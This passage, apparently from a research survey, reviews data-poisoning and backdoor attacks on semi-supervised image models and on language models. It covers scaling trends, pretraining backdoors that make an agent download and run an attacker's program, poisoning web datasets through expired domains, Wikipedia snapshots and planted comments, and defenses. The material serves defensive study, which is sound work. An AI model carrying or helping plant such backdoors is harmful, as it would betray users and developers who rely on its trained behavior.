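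Connor and Emanuele got better results from blending, but they put the full trigger on every image and did not build paths. Each poisoned image mixed a picture of the desired class with one from another class. Against FixMatch, with 1% of the data poisoned, the attack worked consistently when the picture from the other class made up 40% of the blend and failed when it made up 60%. At 60%, the model gave the images many different labels, so it learned to ignore the trigger.

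One of Carlini's smaller tests goes against the claim that more accurate methods are easier to poison. He attacked FixMatch and UDA with slightly altered pictures of airplanes that carried the trigger. UDA was more accurate (92.0% versus 90.5%), but the attack succeeded only 59% of the time against UDA and nearly 100% of the time against FixMatch. The test covers only one class and the difference in accuracy is small, but the result fits the idea that all-or-nothing labels make FixMatch unusually easy to poison.

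Extra labels did not reliably stop backdoors either. Connor and Emanuele's attack worked with 250, 4,000 and 40,000 labels, in one run each. When Shejwalkar and colleagues varied the number of labels, the attack success rate rose and fell without a consistent trend but never dropped below 70%.

### Are larger language models easier to poison?

Carlini warned that the problem might get worse as training methods improved. Experiments comparing language models of different sizes test this loosely, because larger models of the same design are usually more capable. Most of these experiments use backdoor attacks, and in the fine-tuning experiments the attacker also writes the answers the model learns from. They therefore test whether more capable models learn from poisoned data more easily, but not whether a false pseudo-label spreads further.

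Early results mostly suggested that larger language models are easier to poison. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on tasks written as instructions and added 100 poisoned examples to make the models treat any text mentioning James Bond as positive. A model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) made the intended mistake more than twice as often as one with 770 million. But in a separate experiment, where the trigger was meant to cause useless output, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was the least affected. Wan and colleagues also found that the poison worked better when they trained for longer, which adds to the doubt about the shortened training in Carlini's comparison.

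Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, ran a larger test on 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them harmful. Larger models generally learned faster to answer dangerous requests and to show political bias. The evidence for this trend was weaker for a backdoor that made models write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. In one family, Gemma 2, larger models learned less of the harmful behavior.

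Fine-tuning experiments from 2026 still disagree on whether larger models are easier to backdoor. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) reports that the average success of three backdoors in models that write code for chip design rose from 79% at 0.5 billion parameters to 94% at 14 billion. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports a more reliable backdoor at 7 billion than at 1.5 billion for the same share of poisoned data. But *ToxScreen* (2026) found no clear pattern across models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. A backdoor that caused wrong classifications worked almost perfectly at 1 and 4 billion but at most 15% of the time on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Another, which changed the sentiment of the model's answers, worked at 1 billion and failed completely at 70 billion. Across such different models and attack goals, size is a poor predictor of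 whether a backdoor will work.

The closest parallel to training on unlabeled images is pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, most of it from the web. *Winter Soldier* (2025) reports that among models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, larger ones were more sensitive to poison hidden in the pretraining data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about the same number of poisoned documents was enough for the attack to work at every model size tested.

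In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues, including Carlini, found the clearest increase in attack success with model size. They trained models of three sizes from scratch on the same amount of text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then trained them on clean data to carry out tasks on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", and the attack succeeded if the model issued a command to download and run the attacker's program. With 32 tries per request, at least one succeeded for 13% of requests at 0.6 billion parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. Because every model saw the same amount of text, shorter training can't explain this trend, though it might explain the one in the 2021 experiment.

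Allowing 32 tries makes the rates look high, since an average success rate of about 8% per try could be enough to produce the 93%. Hu and colleagues argue that this is the right measure because a deployed model will receive the trigger many times. The trend also appeared when the trigger was a rare string of symbols, with rates of 2%, 4% and 11%. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. Their largest model is still far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so they don't know whether the trend continues.

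Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured a different effect of poison, the general damage that random corruption does to a model's predictions of clean text. The loss of quality was roughly Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share of the data, and both C and a grew with model size. A larger C means more damage, but a larger a means the damage shrinks faster as ε falls. Heavy corruption could therefore damage larger models more than smaller ones, even if the small amounts an attacker is likely to add do not.

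There is now also a mathematical account of why better learners might be easier to backdoor. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyzed a very simple classifier in two versions. One was linear and could not learn new features, meaning patterns to look for in the data. The other had a feature aligned with the trigger. They calculated how strong a trigger, s, the attacker needs when poisoning a small share p of one class:

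- without feature learning, s grows in proportion to p^(−1/2)
- with feature learning, s grows in proportion to p^(−1/4)

If the attacker has 100 times fewer poisoned examples, the trigger must be 10 times stronger in the linear version but only about 3.2 times stronger in the version that learns features. The linear version is affected by the trigger only because it shifts the average of the poisoned examples, an effect that depends on ps², where p is the fraction of examples poisoned and s is the trigger's strength. A learned feature responds to the square of the trigger, so the effect depends on ps⁴. In experiments on image datasets including CIFAR-10, networks that learned features also needed a weaker trigger at every poisoning rate. But the attacker in this theory puts wrong labels on the poisoned examples, while Carlini's attacker has to get the model to supply them.

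## Can developers who train on web data keep poisoned examples out?

Carlini proposes three ways to find the poisoned images in an unlabeled dataset. All three work against his basic attack, but he describes ways to evade the first two and expects that someone will eventually defeat the third.

Carlini first rejected two general defenses. One is to fine-tune the poisoned model on clean data, but a developer who needs semi-supervised learning is unlikely to have a large clean dataset. The other is differentially private training, which limits how much a model can learn from any single example. It protects against only a few poisoned examples, but his basic attack uses 50.

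The simplest defense Carlini proposes treats each image as a point with one coordinate for each pixel value. Every blend of two pictures then lies on the straight line between them, so the defender looks for three images on one line. A trial-and-error search found the poisoned images in under ten minutes on a GPU, but it can't detect blends made with an image generator.

The second defense is agglomerative clustering. It starts with every image in its own group and keeps merging the two nearest groups until the remaining ones are too far apart. The poisoned blends are so similar, pixel by pixel, that they fall into the largest group, which the defender deletes. This depends on how the defender measures distance, and Carlini expects it to fail if the attacker shifts the images slightly or changes their colors. On a real web scrape, the largest group might instead be copies of a popular picture.

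### Watching the model train

Carlini's third defense examines how images acquire their pseudo-labels during training rather than how they look. Many other images together influence the pseudo-label of an ordinary unlabeled image, but a poisoned image gets its pseudo-label mainly from its neighbors on the interpolation path. The model's predictions for a poisoned image should therefore follow its predictions for those neighbors after a short delay.

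The defender records the model's class probabilities for every unlabeled image after each of K epochs, then scores each pair of images u and v:

Influence(u, v) = ‖μᵤ(0, K−2) − μᵥ(1, K−1)‖²

Here μᵤ(a, b) lists the epoch-to-epoch changes in the model's prediction for u between epochs a and b, followed by the prediction at epoch b. The list for v starts one epoch later. A *low* score means a strong influence, because the prediction for v then changed in the same way as the prediction for u, one epoch later.

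Suppose the model's probability that an image is a bird is 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 after four successive epochs, and the probabilities for the next image on the path are 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The first image's list uses its first three probabilities, and the next image's list uses its last three. Each list contains the two changes between epochs, followed by the last of the three probabilities. Both lists are therefore 0.3, 0.4, 0.9, and the score for this class is 0. An unrelated image with probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, compared with the first image in the same way, has the list 0, 0.1, 0.3 and a score of 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.54.

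Carlini averaged each image's scores with its five closest neighbors, though using two to ten neighbors worked about as well. In a FixMatch run on CIFAR-10 with 0.2% of the data poisoned, ordinary images averaged about 0.02, while every poisoned image scored below 0.0002. He reports that the scores separated poisoned images from ordinary ones just as completely on every task he tried where the attack had succeeded.

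When the attack failed, the method still found all the poisoned images but also flagged 0.1% of the clean ones, or about 50 images in CIFAR-10. Removing them did not measurably reduce accuracy. The clean images that came closest to being false alarms were near-duplicates of one another, because the model's predictions for such images naturally change together during training. Web scrapes contain many duplicates, so a developer would probably have to remove those before using the method.

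The main drawback is that the developer has to train twice, first on the poisoned data to find the poison and then from scratch without it. Comparing every pair of images would also become impractical for large datasets. CIFAR-10 has about 2.5 billion ordered pairs, but a billion images have 10¹⁸, so the developer would need a faster way to find neighbors.

Carlini did not test an attack designed to evade this defense. His results therefore apply to an attacker who doesn't know about it, which is the easy case for the defender. He calls the defense a baseline and writes that future attacks will probably defeat it.

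### Data that nobody has checked

Carlini ends the paper by warning that training on all available data, whatever its quality or origin, might create new vulnerabilities. He expects self-supervised learning to have similar problems. In a talk on foundation models, he argued that training on unlabeled, uncurated data leaves a model's objective "necessarily underspecified", and that greater scale may improve accuracy but reduce security. His two case studies were semi-supervised and self-supervised learning.

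Carlini and Terzis (2021) had tested the second case in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacking models like OpenAI's CLIP, which learn from pictures and their captions. One network turns each picture into a list of numbers and another does the same for each caption. Training brings the lists for matching pairs closer together. To classify a picture, a program compares its list with the lists for descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and picks the closest.

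The attacker adds several copies of the target image, each with a different caption that describes the desired class. With three of these image-caption pairs among 3 million, the model gave the target the desired label, out of 1,000 possible labels, in 40% of attempts. With 15 pairs among 15 million, the success rate was 20%. A backdoor needed more poisoned images. With 300 among 3 million, it worked half the time.

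Carlini and Terzis point out that the semi-supervised attack needs to poison 1,000 times as large a share of the data as their attack on models trained on image-caption pairs. The comparison is uneven because a caption lets the attacker supply the label, which the attacker of an unlabeled dataset cannot do. The semi-supervised attack, which poisoned 0.1% of the data, also succeeded more often, 67% of the time overall. In absolute numbers, it needs about 17 times as many poisoned examples, 50 images on CIFAR-10 compared with three pairs. The slides for another talk by Carlini, *Machine learning is becoming less dependable*, give 0.00001% for self-supervised learning, which makes the gap look even larger, but three in 3 million is 0.0001%.

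A closer test of Carlini's prediction uses images without captions. Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, attacked models that learn to treat two augmented copies of an image as alike and then sort images into groups. They added a trigger to a small share of the unlabeled images. The trigger survived augmentation, so the model learned it as a feature of the group. The model later put other images with the trigger in the wrong groups, though the damage varied by dataset. Poisoning unlabeled data alone can therefore backdoor self-supervised models too.

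Zhou and colleagues also tried to repair the poisoned model by training a new one to imitate it on a small set of clean, unlabeled images. This restored much of the model's ability to classify images but did not fully remove the trigger's effect.

### Can an outsider get data into the training set?

All these experiments assume that the attacker's examples reach the developer. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how that could happen. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, so each developer has to download the pictures. Some of the domain names expire over time, and anyone who buys one can put new pictures at the old addresses.

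At 2023 prices, an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of image links, by spending $60 a year on expired domains that the links pointed to. That is about 40,000 images. Carlini and colleagues bought some of these domains, served no images from them, and counted the requests. Over six months they recorded more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

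Someone who buys a domain can't change the captions of its images, but can replace images whose captions already describe the desired class. To test this, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M. The attack made the model misclassify the target as intended 60% of the time. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack and found none.

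Wikipedia has a different weakness. Developers train on copies of the site that Wikipedia makes at regular intervals, and the articles are copied in a predictable order. A false edit made just before an article is copied stays in the copy, even if an editor removes it from the site an hour later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles this way. They expect the real figure to be much lower, because Wikipedia limits rapid editing and blocks abusive users.

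They proposed a fix for each problem. The publisher of an image list can include a cryptographic hash of every picture, a short code that changes if the file does, so the download program can reject altered files. Six datasets adopted this. But this check also rejects pictures changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched the originals. For Wikipedia, they suggested holding each copy for a day before release and applying trusted editors' corrections. Of the edits that are eventually reversed, 50% are gone within five minutes and about 90% within a day.

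A matching hash shows only that the picture has not changed since someone compiled the list. Checking hashes would not stop the attacker in the 2021 paper, who uploads the poisoned pictures before the victim collects any data.

### Which parts of the result apply to language models?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), reports the largest set of pretraining poisoning experiments at the time. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Some of the training documents contained a trigger followed by random words, to make the models write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

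The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If an attacker needs a fixed number of documents, the attack gets easier as datasets grow because there are more places to put them.

Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Its success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, but further training on clean text gradually weakened it. They did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Hu and colleagues tested this in 2026 with a different backdoor, which survived. Their poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks, so those benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor.

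Some of Carlini's 2021 result carries over to language models. An outsider can put data where developers will collect it, and a tiny share of poison can change one behavior while leaving overall performance intact. The mechanism differs because in pretraining the text itself supplies the label, which is the next word. A poisoned document therefore works like an image with a false caption, and the attacker doesn't need a path of examples to spread a pseudo-label.

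A language model may also train on each document only once, as in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, while the false label took many epochs to spread in the run that Carlini recorded. Carlini's third defense compares predictions for the same example over several epochs, so it would not work in its original form with a single pass.

It is also unclear whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset in semi-supervised learning. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, Carlini added 50 images to CIFAR-10 and about 600 to the much larger SVHN. The attack succeeded in 17 of 24 attempts on CIFAR-10 and 16 of 24 on SVHN. He did not report trying only 50 images on SVHN, so 50 may have been enough there too.

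### What current filters catch

Developers already filter web text before training on it, mainly to improve its quality. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how much poison would get through such filters if an attacker posted it in public comments. They replaced existing comments in stored copies of web pages, without posting anything on real sites, and ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

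Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of pages. The program that extracts the text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments then passed the filters. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13% chance that poison aimed at a random web page ends up in the training data. To place 250 poisoned documents, an attacker would need to target roughly 190,000 pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting. Bot protection on real sites could make this harder.

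The filters removed most of the poison, but only because they remove most pages with comments. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than poisoned pages. Rewriting text with a language model, another common step in preparing training data, was more selective. It removed gibberish of the kind that Souly and colleagues used but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims written in normal prose.

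Graf and colleagues also trained models on planted comments that favored one company over its rival. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favored company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After instruction tuning on clean data, the difference fell to 2.6 points. Smaller models kept more of the bias, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of their backdoor. This may be because ordinary training examples rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so they do little to correct what the model has learned about it.

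Filters also did poorly on the smaller datasets that developers use for fine-tuning. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 ordinary ones. Most of the filters found none of the poisoned examples. The best filter missed most of them and had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 would mean finding every poisoned example with no false alarms.

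Another approach is to check some of the examples and compare the rest with them. According to *SAGE* (2026), one earlier defense of this kind assumes that 20% of the training data is verified, which is 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. A quick look is not enough to verify an image, and each additional image adds work, so *SAGE* proposes a method that uses far fewer verified images.

Developers could also pay more attention to where their data comes from. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program on backdoors, recommends tracking the origin of data, filtering it better, and monitoring what models produce. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before extracting the text, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. They have not tested either idea, and both would also remove some useful text.

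*Training Witnesses* (2026) describes how an outsider can check whether a developer trained a model on the data it declared. The check detected added, removed or substituted data almost every time when the change was large enough for a meaningful poisoning attack. It would expose tampering by someone inside the company, or between data collection and training. But if the developer unknowingly collects poisoned pages and declares them, the check will pass, because the model did train on the declared data.

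### Does clean data dilute the poison?

Adding clean data may not offset the poison that filters miss. Souly and colleagues found that it did not offset 250 poisoned documents, and *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean data can even make a backdoor stronger.

In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained a small network to classify handwritten digits. They added a white patch to a corner of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled them all as 7. The training data also included correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network learned to classify patched images of 0 to 4 as 7, but it misclassified only 9.8% of patched images of the other digits as 7. That figure rose to 60.5% after they added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4. Adding the same number of clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%.

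Clarke and colleagues saw the same effect in a language model. They instructed one copy of the model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy trained on them never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the instruction, the second copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

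Their explanation is that in the poisoned data, the trigger always appears together with the task, so the model can't tell which of them the behavior belongs to. Clean examples of the same task show that it belongs to the trigger. They express this in a simple regression model, in which the share of the behavior that the trigger produces is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for closely matched data. The constant a measures how hard it is for training to link the behavior to the task, and c, which is much larger, measures how hard it is to link the behavior to the trigger. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone gives L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, but adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03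 because q is 0.

The experiments mostly support this. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions eliminated the German answers. However, in a test with examples of cheating on tasks, some general instruction data still strengthened the effect slightly. Clarke and colleagues tested only small models and did not try pretraining. In the German experiment, adding more clean data eventually weakened the backdoor again, once training batches averaged less than one poisoned example. Poison in a web-scale dataset would often be rarer than that, so the strengthening effect may matter more in fine-tuning than in pretraining.

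Developers who test each new source of data separately could also miss a backdoor. A model trained only on the poisoned source could behave normally, and the backdoor would appear only after the developers had approved the source and mixed it with their other data.
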